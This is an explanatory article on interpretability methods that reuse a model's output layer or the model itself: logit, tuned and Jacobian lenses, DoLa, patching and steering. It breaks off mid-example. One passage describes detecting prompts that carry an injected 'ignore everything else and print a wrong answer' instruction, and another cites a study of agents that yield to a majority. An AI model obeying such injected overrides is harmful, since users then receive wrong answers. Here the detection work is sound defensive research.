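# Interpretability tools that reuse a model's own components: what they measure and when they distort

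## Background: internal states, output machinery and borrowed readouts

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time. Before each piece, it computes a long series of intermediate states, each a list of several thousand numbers that people can't interpret just by reading them. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these states represent, and many of their tools reuse parts of the model being studied. For example, a researcher can feed an intermediate state to the model's output layer to see which words come out, or insert it into a new prompt so that the model describes it. These tools need little preparation and give results in plain words. However, the reused part, or borrowed component, was trained for a different job, so its output can depend on the component itself as well as on the state.

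### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The splits can fall in odd places, although vocabularies are large. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The open models in *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, have vocabularies of between 128,256 and 262,144 tokens. An embedding table maps each token to a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is typically in the thousands.

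At each token position the model then keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding of the token there. The layers do not replace this vector. Each one reads it and adds something to it. An activation, for which the symbol h stands from here on, is the vector that the model holds at one layer and one token position. If a_k is what the attention part of layer k adds, and m_k what its feed-forward part adds, then a model with L layers ends up with

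h_final = h_0 + a_1 + m_1 + a_2 + m_2 + … + a_L + m_L

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the computation as this sum, leaving aside some rescaling inside the layers, because it splits the result into contributions from individual parts. More important here, the sum also means that an activation from layer 10 has the same width as one from the last layer. Any part that accepts a last-layer activation will therefore accept one from layer 10, though it may not process it correctly.

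Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies every activation by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, but not later ones. It divides these scores by the square root of the number of entries in a key, then applies a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the average by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream.

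The feed-forward layer (also called the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. In its classic form, the layer multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to make the vector several times wider, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to width d. The entries of the wide vector are the layer's neurons.

*Week 1*, a page from a Northeastern University course on interpretability, uses the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" as an example. At the last word, the residual stream initially holds little more than the identity of the token "the". Attention brings in information from the musician's name and the verb, the feed-forward layers add what the model has learned about them, and the final vector yields the prediction "trumpet".

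Getting from that vector to the word takes three operations. A final normalization rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding, a matrix W_U with one row for every token in the vocabulary, multiplies the rescaled vector, which gives each token a score (a logit) equal to the dot product of the token's row with the vector. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(W_U norm(h_final))

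The model computes such a prediction at every position of the input, but only the last one determines the next token. The program then appends that token to the text and runs the model again.

Every tool that reuses this formula has two of its features. First, it ranks the whole vocabulary for any vector of the right width, even random noise, so no output indicates that the vector contains nothing readable. Second, the normalization removes the vector's size, so a short vector and a long one that point the same way give practically the same ranking.

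Some recent models modify the simple running sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model that widens the residual stream into several parallel streams. Each layer takes a learned mixture of the streams as its input and writes its output back across them, and another learned matrix mixes the streams between layers. Such a model has no single h at a given layer and position, so anyone who wants to read one must first choose how to combine the streams.

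### The general form of a borrowed readout

Most of the tools in question share one form. Take an activation h, optionally transform it with a map T, and pass the result to a part D that the model already has:

readout = D(T(h))

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of treating these tools as one family. A researcher applies a mapping T to the activation h, chooses a prompt, a layer and a position, and replaces the activation there with T(h). The rest of the model then runs as usual. If the chosen layer is the last one, only the output step remains, and the procedure reduces to softmax(W_U T(h)), with normalization omitted from the notation.

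For a lens, T is either nothing or a matrix that maps the earlier activation towards the final layer's format, and D is the final normalization and the unembedding. For a decoder readout, T puts the activation into the shape the decoder accepts, often leaving it unchanged, and D is a larger generative part of the model. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026), for example, uses the image generator of a combined text-and-image model to turn the model's hidden states into pictures. For an explainer, T fits the activation into a position in a prompt, and D is an entire language model, often a copy of the one under study, which continues the prompt.

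The distinctions between these are not sharp. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), a study of a model that runs the same layers repeatedly, the "coda lens" sends a hidden state through the model's last two transformer blocks before the unembedding, so D is much more than one matrix. Attention weights do not fit the form at all, because the model already computes them and a researcher who treats them as an explanation reads them directly. They belong here because they raise the same doubt, since they exist to mix values and nobody designed them to show what matters to the answer.

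The usual alternative is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on labelled activations. A linear probe computes g(W_probe h + b), where g turns the scores into a prediction. To build one for sentiment, a researcher labels texts as positive or negative, records the model's activations on them, and fits W_probe and b so that the predictions match the labels, without changing the language model.

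Borrowed readouts have several advantages over probes. A probe tests for one property, which researchers must choose in advance and gather examples for. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, point out that even lenses that need training don't need labels, because the training target is the model's own final prediction, and that one lens can then be used for many analyses. A lens scores the whole vocabulary, so it can reveal a concept that nobody was looking for. An explainer goes further and produces sentences.

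The drawback is that D was trained on a different kind of input. During training, the unembedding received activations only from the end of the network. An earlier layer may represent the same information along different directions, and the unembedding will then miss it or translate it into the wrong words. A similar problem arises with whole models. Barez and colleagues warn that inserting an activation into an unrelated prompt can push the model into a state unlike any that occurred in training, which distorts the description.

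D also adds its own biases and knowledge to the readout. When researchers apply the unembedding to the middle layers of a model that is translating from French to Chinese, English words appear. The model may really pass through English, but Northeastern's teaching material raises another possibility, that an unembedding trained mostly on English text projects almost any vector onto English tokens more readily than onto others. The problem grows with a larger D. Suppose a researcher replaces X in the prompt "The capital of X is" with an activation for "France", and the model answers "Paris". The activation may have contained the capital, or only the country, with the remaining layers supplying the capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what the model can decode from an activation with the help of later computation, not that the activation stored all of it.

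A probe avoids the mismatch because it is trained on the same kind of activation that it will read. But it may detect something that only correlates with the property in the training examples, and a flexible enough probe can compute the property on its own, or memorize the labels, when the activation does not encode the property in any useful sense. The standard check is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and measure how much better the original performs.

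A borrowed D and a purpose-built one can give very different results for the same model. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested eight instruction-tuned models on 80 yes-or-no questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. The correct answer follows the premise. A linear probe on the activation at the last prompt token recovered that answer with an accuracy of at least 0.969 in every model, while the models' own answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time. The logit lens, which sends the intermediate activation through the model's final normalization and unembedding, had an accuracy between 0.50 and 0.58, close to chance. Someone using only the lens might have concluded that the models had not worked out the answer at that depth. Eighty questions is a small set, but the gap between probe and output is far too wide to be noise,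 and probes trained on shuffled labels did much worse than the real ones.

### Present, used, or ready to be said

When a tool shows *Paris*, people easily infer that "the model is thinking of Paris", which can mean at least three things.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that some procedure can recover it from the activation. A successful probe is good evidence for this. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is absent, because a different probe might have succeeded. The same is true of a failed lens, and Ding and Zhang's result is an example.

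A stronger claim is that the model uses the information, so that its later computation would change without it. Showing that the information is present doesn't establish this. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) broke down a truthfulness probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features, which are directions in activation space that a separate network had learned to identify. It ranked the features by their importance to the probe, and again by how strongly the model's own true-or-false answer responded to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing features that were on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Most of the features the probe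 relied on therefore had relatively little effect on the model's answer.

The third claim is that the model is disposed to say a word, meaning that the activation makes the word more likely to appear in the output, either now or later if the occasion arises. This is close to what the output layer measures, since its only function is to turn vectors into next tokens. A disposition to say a word is easy to mistake for use of that word, but either can occur without the other. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages in Spanish and other languages, with different tasks. "Spanish" appeared in their lens readouts whatever the task was. They then replaced the part of the activation that the lens associates with "Spanish" with the part it associates with "French". When asked to name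 the language, the model now answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it did not depend on the word for that task even though the word was in the readout.

Conversely, a model can be relying on a quantity even when the readout doesn't show it. In one task, the model continued a text with lines of fixed width and broke the lines at about the right column, which requires some internal count of characters. No numbers appeared in the readouts, and swapping the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the count outright, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

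### Changing an activation to test a reading

All of these readouts only observe the model. To support a claim that the model uses the information a readout finds, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes. They mostly do this in one of three ways.

Patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with an activation from another run. Lincroft and colleagues give a simple example with two nearly identical prompts. One mentions the Eiffel Tower and leads the model to answer "Paris"; the other mentions the Colosseum and leads to "Rome". A third run uses the Colosseum prompt, but with the activation at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. The answer did change in their demonstration. The logit lens had ranked "France"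 first and "Paris" third for the copied activation, so its reading agreed with the patching result. Explainers use the same operation to get a description out of the model.

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. Gurnee and colleagues added the direction for "lightning" to the model's activations on a user's message that asked whether it could detect an implanted thought. The model said "lightning" only when its reply reached the point where it had to name the thought. This is a very direct demonstration of a disposition to say something.

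In ablation, researchers set a component's output to zero or to its average, or they remove a single direction v from the activation h by subtracting the projection of h onto v, which gives h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v. If behaviour changes, the model was using what they removed, provided the removal did not damage something else. If nothing changes, researchers can conclude less, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

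Different interventions on the same information can also give different results. Ding and Zhang tried all three kinds on the signal that carried the correct answer in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Ablating the signal at a late layer removed 96% of the difference between the model's predictions on paired questions with cause and effect reversed, while removing a random direction of the same kind had almost no effect. However, pushing the activation along the signal barely changed the model's yes-or-no accuracy. Patching in the whole activation from a matched question that agreed with common sense corrected 57% of the answers the model had got wrong. The model evidently used the signal to tell the paired questions apart, but the signal alone was not enough to determine its answers.

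## The logit lens: applying the output layer early

The simplest borrowed readout uses the output layer and nothing else. A researcher runs the model on a text as usual and saves the activation h at every layer and token position. Each saved activation then takes the place of h_final in the model's output formula:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Researchers usually print the results as a grid, with a column for each position in the text and a row for each layer. Each cell shows only the top token for that activation, so a column shows how the top token changes with depth. The logit lens needs no training.

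### The first readings of GPT-2

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the technique in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. Most of the post's examples come from a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 48 layers, activations of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into token scores at the end, so it was natural to try that matrix on the vectors in between.

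The main test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the earliest layers, the top tokens were sometimes nonsense, such as "Garland". Later layers gave words of the right general kind, then better guesses, and the distribution was often close to the final one long before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens first completed the word as "autoreceptor" and later as the correct "autoregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million", but the model's final prediction was a comma and the actual next word was "billion".

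The input tokens almost never appeared in the readouts. After a single layer, the lens distribution already resembled the final output more than the input. This was odd because models often need to copy an earlier word. In one test, the text contained "when people say plasma", and then "when people say" again. The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word reached the top of the readout only in the last few layers. The model must have kept the word in some form to retrieve it. nostalgebraist later added to the post that input tokens often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,000, and that the rank of "plasma" stayed unusually high. nostalgebraist had warned from the start that activations probably contain information that scores over tokens cannot reveal.

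### Why the output layer can read earlier activations

nostalgebraist gave two reasons why the trick works at all. Since each layer only adds to the residual stream, a direction keeps its meaning from one layer to the next unless training gives the model some reason to change it. Training also usually penalizes large weights. Because the penalty grows with the square of a weight, many small changes cost less than one large change, and the model tends to spread its work over many layers.

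Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, state exactly what the lens leaves out. Let h be the activation after layer ℓ, and let F_k be everything that layer k adds. The two computations are then

model: softmax(W_U norm(h + F_(ℓ+1) + … + F_L))

logit lens: softmax(W_U norm(h))

The lens sets all the remaining additions to zero. This does little harm if they are small, or if they mostly strengthen the tokens that are already ahead.

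There is some evidence that later layers refine a prediction in this way. For each layer of Pythia 6.9B, an open model, Belrose and colleagues compared what the layer added with the direction that would reduce the prediction error fastest. At every layer, the two were at least slightly aligned 95% of the time or more. The cosine similarity never exceeded 0.05, but that is much larger than chance would give for vectors with millions of entries. They also deleted each layer in turn, and only deleting the first did much damage. However, this shows only that the model can do without any single layer after the first, whereas a logit lens at layer 10 of a 32-layer model deletes 22 layers at once.

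### A rotation that defeats the lens

In the 2020 post, nostalgebraist described a kind of model for which the lens would fail. Each layer could rotate its input before doing anything else. The rotation would lose no information, but applying the output matrix to the intermediate vectors would not produce meaningful predictions.

A case with two numbers is enough to see this. Take a model with two tokens in its vocabulary, activations of the form (x, y), and the identity matrix as W_U, so that x is the score of the first token and y the score of the second. Ignore normalization. Suppose that the remaining layers turn every activation (x, y) into (−y, x), a rotation by 90 degrees. For h = (3, 1), the lens gives the first token a probability of

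e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88

The model itself goes on to compute (−1, 3), which gives the second token a probability of

e³ / (e³ + e⁻¹) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.98

The lens left out the (−4, 2) that the later layers added to the activation. You can't see the problem from the readout, because 88% looks like a fairly confident prediction. The activation still determines the answer completely, and a lens that applied the same rotation first would agree with the model on every input.

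The lens readout is consistent with two explanations. This layer may have encoded "second token" as (3, 1), and the rotation only changed how it was encoded. Or the model may really have favoured the first token at this point, and later layers reversed that. Barez and colleagues, like many others, describe the readout as what the model would predict if computation stopped at that layer. This describes the procedure correctly, but nobody trained the model to stop there, so the description does not settle which explanation is true.

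### How readings go wrong in real models

The lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 and much worse on several other models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models. Sending each activation through the last transformer layer before the output step helped only partly. When Belrose and colleagues applied this extended version to GPT-Neo-2.7B, they got no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

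They found a different failure in BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M. In more than half of the layers, the top token was often the input token itself and not a plausible next word. This probably happens partly because these models use the same matrix for input and output. The residual stream begins as the input token's embedding, and the same matrix turns it back into that token. For this reason, *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) excludes the embedding layer from its readings of models that share a matrix. But GPT-2 shares its matrix too, and its readouts almost never repeated the input, so sharing can't be the whole explanation.

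Several distortions can occur together in one model. The rotation example isolates one, a change of coordinates, which is mostly gradual in real models. Belrose and colleagues measured this change with covariance matrices, which record how much a layer's activations vary in each direction and which entries vary together. To compare two layers, they multiplied the matrices entry by entry, summed the products and divided by the product of the matrices' norms, so that a score of 1 means the same pattern of variation. In Pythia 12B, the similarity fell as the number of layers between the two grew. The pattern at the final layer, the only layer whose output the unembedding was trained on, often differed sharply from the patterns just before it.

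A second measurement showed that this drift affects readings. Belrose and colleagues trained a corrective map for each layer, then applied it to activations from other layers. Predictions got only slightly worse at neighbouring layers, and the decline was larger where the layers' covariance matrices were less alike (the rank correlation between similarity and decline was −0.78).

Differences in vector length can also distort the lens's output. The final normalization was trained on vectors from the end of the network, and earlier vectors can have very different lengths. Suppose the activation in the two-token example were (0.3, 0.1), with the same direction as before but a tenth of the length. Without normalization, the lens would give the first token 55%. If normalization first stretched the vector to (3, 1), the lens would give 88% again. Omitting normalization can produce near-even probabilities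 merely because an early activation is short, while including it can turn a weak signal into a high probability, so the probability is a poor measure of how far the prediction has settled on one token.

Researchers handle normalization differently. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) defines the logit lens with the final normalization, while *LLM Microscope* (2025) defines it without any. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, uses the normalization that corresponds to the vector's position within the layer. In 2020, nostalgebraist normalized the vectors but left out the learned rescaling of individual entries that follows. These versions can give different readouts for the same activation, so two "logit lens" results are not always comparable.

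A few very large entries can also dominate an activation. In Pythia 12B, two such entries appear at layer 4 and account for most of the covariance from then on. When Belrose and colleagues removed them from the comparison, the smooth drift became visible. Large entries cause problems for the lens because they are spread unevenly across layers. A single huge entry makes up most of a vector's length, so normalization shrinks all the others. Tokens whose rows in W_U have a large value at that entry also gain or lose score on almost every input.

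*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that in many modern models, some entries of the last layer's activations take extreme values on most inputs. Together with the unembedding, these entries raise the scores of frequent tokens, a sensible default that the other entries can outweigh when the context calls for a rarer word. An earlier activation may lack the extreme entries, so that the lens favors frequent tokens too little, or it may have them without the values that normally counteract them, so that the lens favors frequent tokens too much.

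The last distortion is a preference for certain tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues measured it by averaging the lens's distribution over many positions and comparing the result with the average of the model's own predictions. An unbiased lens could be wrong at individual positions, but its average would match the model's. They expressed the gap as a KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are equal. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the gap between the final outputs of the models Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B was 0.0068 bits.

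At least part of the bias probably arises because the later layers add roughly the same vector on every input, which the output layer comes to rely on and the lens leaves out. The bias also makes it hard to interpret a column of lens readouts as a belief that the model updates as it processes the text. A rational belief shouldn't change in a direction that an observer can predict, but someone who knew the lens's bias could predict, for any text, how its early predictions would change on average.

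A preference for common tokens isn't always an error, though. Gupta and colleagues used a lens with trained corrections and found that more than 75% of top tokens at the first layer of Pythia 6.9B were among the ten most frequent in English Wikipedia, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. To check whether the lens had learned this preference in training, they cut the most frequent token's influence on that training by a factor of 1,000, and it still dominated the early readouts. They conclude that the early layers contain little information about the context, so common tokens are the best prediction available. The preference may belong to the model, but a lens trained to predict the output from an activation with little information in it would also favor common tokens.

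These distortions matter because the lens is commonly used to find the layer at which a model's answer stops changing. Belrose and colleagues compared these layer estimates with when Pythia 12B learned each example during training, expecting examples learned later to need more layers. With logit lens estimates, the rank correlation was 0.62 on PiQA, a test of physical common sense, but −0.34 on QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, so a researcher's conclusion could have depended on which task they tested.

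### DoLa: a decoding method that depends on early readouts

If early readouts are informative, they should help improve a model's answers. DoLa, a method that Chuang and colleagues published in 2024, tries to use them this way. Its premise is that factual knowledge enters the prediction mostly in later layers, so a token whose probability rises a lot between an early layer and the last one is more likely to be true.

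For each new token, DoLa applies the logit lens at a set of candidate layers and picks the layer P whose distribution differs most from the final one. It then scores each token x by

log (q_L(x) / q_P(x))

where q_L is the model's final distribution and q_P the early readout. Tokens whose final probability is below a set fraction of the top token's are excluded, and a softmax turns the remaining scores into probabilities. Suppose the final layer gives "Sydney" 50% and "Canberra" 40% as the capital of Australia, and the early readout gives them 25% and 1%. The ratios are 2 and 40, so DoLa chooses "Canberra".

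The original study reported results only for the first generation of Meta's Llama models. In *Steering off Course*, Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families, searching for the best settings for each. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the news part of FACTOR, where the task is to prefer a true continuation of a text to false ones. The table gives some of their results in percent, first without DoLa and then with it.

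| Model | TruthfulQA, accuracy with one right option | TruthfulQA, share of probability on right options | FACTOR, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
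| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

DoLa helps Llama 1 on both tests and Pythia on one. It makes almost no difference for most of the other models, and it makes the large Qwen model considerably worse on TruthfulQA.

Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues also found that Chuang and colleagues had added up the raw scores of an answer's tokens as if they were log-probabilities. Log-probabilities are never positive, but these scores all were, so each extra token raised an answer's total. This favored longer answers, and on TruthfulQA the longest answer is often the right one. To show how much this matters, Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues shifted the ordinary final-layer scores to make them positive and added 20 to each, without using any early layer. Llama 1 7B rose from 25.7% to 31.8%, the same score it gets with correctly scored DoLa. OLMo 7B, which gains nothing from DoLa under correct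 scoring, rose from 25.1% to 34.4%.

This may explain a disagreement with more recent work. Sakai and colleagues report that DoLa raises Mistral 7B from 30.8% to 35.1% on the same TruthfulQA measure, while Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues found no change for the same model. Sakai and colleagues followed the original evaluation protocol, so some of their gain could come from answer length rather than from the early layers.

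The contrast adds so little in most models because an early readout contains almost nothing that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues followed the lens probabilities of both through the layers and found that they stayed low, then rose sharply at the same layer. OLMo already showed this pattern after 100 billion tokens of training. Gemma 2 9B differed, with a top-token probability close to 1 in its early layers.

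*PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on 1,000 trivia questions, the early readouts DoLa used in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the final output. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread, and the maximum for this model's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is 11.76, so the early readouts were almost perfectly uniform. On average, fewer than one of their top 25 tokens was also in the final output's top 25. When the early readout is uniform, dividing the final distribution by it changes only the overall scale, which the softmax removes, so DoLa returns the model's original ranking. DoLa's selection rule makes this more likely, because it picks the layer whose readout differs most from the final one, and that layer is often just the least readable. Yu and colleagues found that DoLa often chose the earliest layer it was allowed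 to use.

Their alternative is to remove several middle layers and run the activation through all the rest, including the last ones. The resulting distribution had an entropy of 2.27 and shared 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model's. The late layers evidently matter much more for preparing the output layer's input than any particular few in the middle.

### What the lens recovers in later layers

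The logit lens is easiest to justify near the end of the network, where it skips few layers. Gurnee and colleagues, whose own lens corrects for the skipped layers, consider the uncorrected version reasonable there and call it "quite useful in practice". They tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering the layers from 0 to 100 by depth. In one prompt, the model had to work out that a planet was Mars before answering "red". The logit lens gave meaningless fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, then showed "Mars" and later "red" in higher layers. On a prompt with mental arithmetic, it showed the intermediate result "nine" before the answer "seven". Useful intermediate concepts appeared between about layers 62 and 92, after which the lens mostly showed the next token. On two other prompts, a protein sequence and a face drawn in text characters, its output was largely noise at every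 depth.

"Mars" was never a candidate for the next word, so in this range the lens can show steps in a computation as well as early predictions of the output. Lincroft and colleagues point out that a top token may also be something that later layers will overwrite. The ranking alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

An intervention experiment also supports trusting the lens more at later layers. In Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues took the directions that most affected the lens and replaced the activation's values along them with values from another text. They compared the resulting change in the lens readout with the change in the model's output. The two changes agreed better at later layers.

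Some researchers now use only the layers in this range. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses only the last ten layers, because fragments of romanized words are legible there and earlier readouts can be poorly calibrated. It treats the readouts as a sign that information is decodable, not as direct evidence of a cause. Choosing layers by legibility is risky, however, because it favours readings that look the way the researcher expects.

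Some uses of the logit lens don't require a faithful readout. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions, some with an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. They recorded the lens probabilities of the answer options at every layer and trained a standard outlier detector on the normal prompts alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored between 0.53 and 0.95 across nine tasks. It could work as long as the probabilities differed consistently between normal and manipulated prompts, even if they didn't describe what the model was computing.

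## The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens: correcting for the layers in between

The logit lens fails on many early activations because it leaves out the later layers' computation. Two newer tools keep the model's output layer but first multiply the activation by a matrix that approximates the missing layers. Researchers train the tuned lens's matrix to predict the model's output, and compute the matrix for the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from the model's derivatives. The two lenses can give different words for the same activation.

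### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens in the 2023 paper that documented many of the logit lens's distortions. It makes two corrections. Because later layers add roughly the same vector on every input, the lens adds a learned constant b_ℓ at each layer ℓ. Because layers represent information along different directions, it also multiplies the activation by a learned matrix A_ℓ:

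tuned lens_ℓ(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

The tuned lens has an affine map (a matrix followed by an added constant) for each layer. It leaves the model's normalization and W_U unchanged. It would handle the earlier rotation example perfectly, since A_ℓ could be the rotation.

The training target is the model's own final prediction. If p is the model's distribution at some position and q_ℓ is the lens's distribution there, the loss is the KL divergence

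Σ_v p(v) log (p(v) / q_ℓ(v))

summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary and averaged over positions. It reaches zero only when the lens reproduces the whole distribution. The word that actually comes next in the text plays no part. Belrose and colleagues argue that the lens therefore has no incentive to learn things the model doesn't know, which can happen when researchers train probes on correct labels. But the loss does reward the lens for guessing what the later layers will conclude, even if the activation doesn't contain that conclusion yet.

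Each map starts as the identity, so the tuned lens matches the logit lens before training. Training runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total. Belrose and colleagues also tried learning a new unembedding for every layer, but this required much larger matrices and more training, and often gave worse predictions.

The tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens at every depth, in models of up to 20 billion parameters, and its average output was much closer to the model's. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens gave sensible predictions at depths where the logit lens had shown nothing interpretable. A lens trained on the base model LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it. On ordinary text, the transferred lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than a lens trained on Vicuna itself, and on chat data the two lenses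 did not differ significantly.

Belrose and colleagues also took the directions that most affected the tuned lens and removed them from the model's activations. Removing them tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too, so the lens was using at least some of the same information as the model.

For several years, the resources needed for training limited such lenses to models of up to about 20 billion parameters. In August 2026, Pettyjohn and colleagues reduced these requirements by restricting A_ℓ to the identity plus a product of two thin matrices, one with r columns and the other with r rows. With d = 4,096 and r = 64, a map has about 0.5 million learned numbers instead of 16.8 million. They also computed the loss on only part of the vocabulary. These changes let them train 482 lenses for Llama-3.3-70B, covering the residual stream and the outputs of attention and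 feed-forward layers.

In their tests on GPT-2 small, the early layers were the hardest to fit. The thin lens agreed with a full one on the top token 89% of the time at the last layer, but only 57% at the first. The full lens also had its largest errors in the early layers.

Another of their results is a reason not to interpret the learned matrix itself. When they compressed the difference between a full matrix and the identity to 64 dimensions, they kept only 59% of it, measured by squared entries, and the loss at the last layer rose by 54%. Yet a lens trained with 64 dimensions from the start came within 7% of the full lens's loss. Quite different matrices can therefore give nearly the same readouts, because they only have to agree on activations that occur, and only on the parts that affect the output.

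### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). It is based on how the final residual stream responds to a very small change in an earlier activation. If one entry of the activation increases slightly, each entry of the final vector changes by some multiple of that increase. The Jacobian is the d-by-d matrix of these multiples. For an activation at layer ℓ and position t, and a final vector at position t′, it is written ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

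The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, so the lens uses an average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens_ℓ(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ is the identity, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. The average excludes positions before t because information in the model only flows forward.

Averaging is meant to separate an activation's general effect on the output from its effects in particular contexts. Adding a little "Mars" to the activation might make "red" more likely in a question about a planet's colour, and "war" more likely in a text about Roman gods. If it also makes the model somewhat more likely to say "Mars" in many contexts, that effect remains in the average while the others mostly shrink. Later positions matter because a model often works out a concept well before it has occasion to say it.

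The lens also assigns a direction to each token. If u_w is the row of W_U for token w, then the token's score before normalization is

u_w · (J_ℓ h) = (J_ℓᵀ u_w) · h

so J_ℓᵀ u_w is the direction at layer ℓ that raises the score of w fastest, on average. Researchers can measure how much of this direction an activation contains, add more of it, or remove it.

To compute J_ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, sampled from text like that used to train language models. For each prompt, they ran the model once, stored the activations, and then ran a backward pass, the standard procedure for computing derivatives, for each of the d entries of the final vector. Each pass starts from its entry at all positions at once and gives the corresponding row of the Jacobian for every layer. They then averaged the results over source positions and prompts. Their published algorithm adds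 up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, but with prompts of equal length this changes only the overall scale, which the normalization removes.

For a model with d = 4,096, the full procedure takes about 4.1 million backward passes, although many can run in parallel. Researchers run it only once per model, and reading an activation then takes one extra matrix multiplication. The method also works with far less data. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, a J-lens computed from 10 prompts was better than the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding intermediate concepts.

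The results changed little when Gurnee and colleagues varied the method, for example by taking medians instead of means. Their default for Sonnet 4.5 stops at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts. Holding the attention weights fixed while computing the derivatives sometimes gave directions with a larger effect on the output.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes what remains after averaging as a product of three factors: how strongly the later layers amplify a direction, how consistent its effect is at different distances along the text, and how consistent it is across contexts. If a direction raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, the last factor is zero and the lens misses the direction, however much the model relies on it in each context.

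### Why one lens reads "Mars" and the other "red"

A small example shows why the two lenses can disagree. Suppose a model has to name the colour of a planet, and two entries of an activation matter, one for "Mars" and one for "red". The activation is (1, 0) on the half of the prompts where the planet is Mars, and (0, 0) on the rest. The later layers keep the first entry unchanged and add 2 to the second whenever the first is above 0.5. The vocabulary contains only "Mars" and "red", W_U is the identity, and we ignore normalization.

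When the planet is Mars, the later layers turn (1, 0) into (1, 2), and the model says "red" with a probability of

e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73

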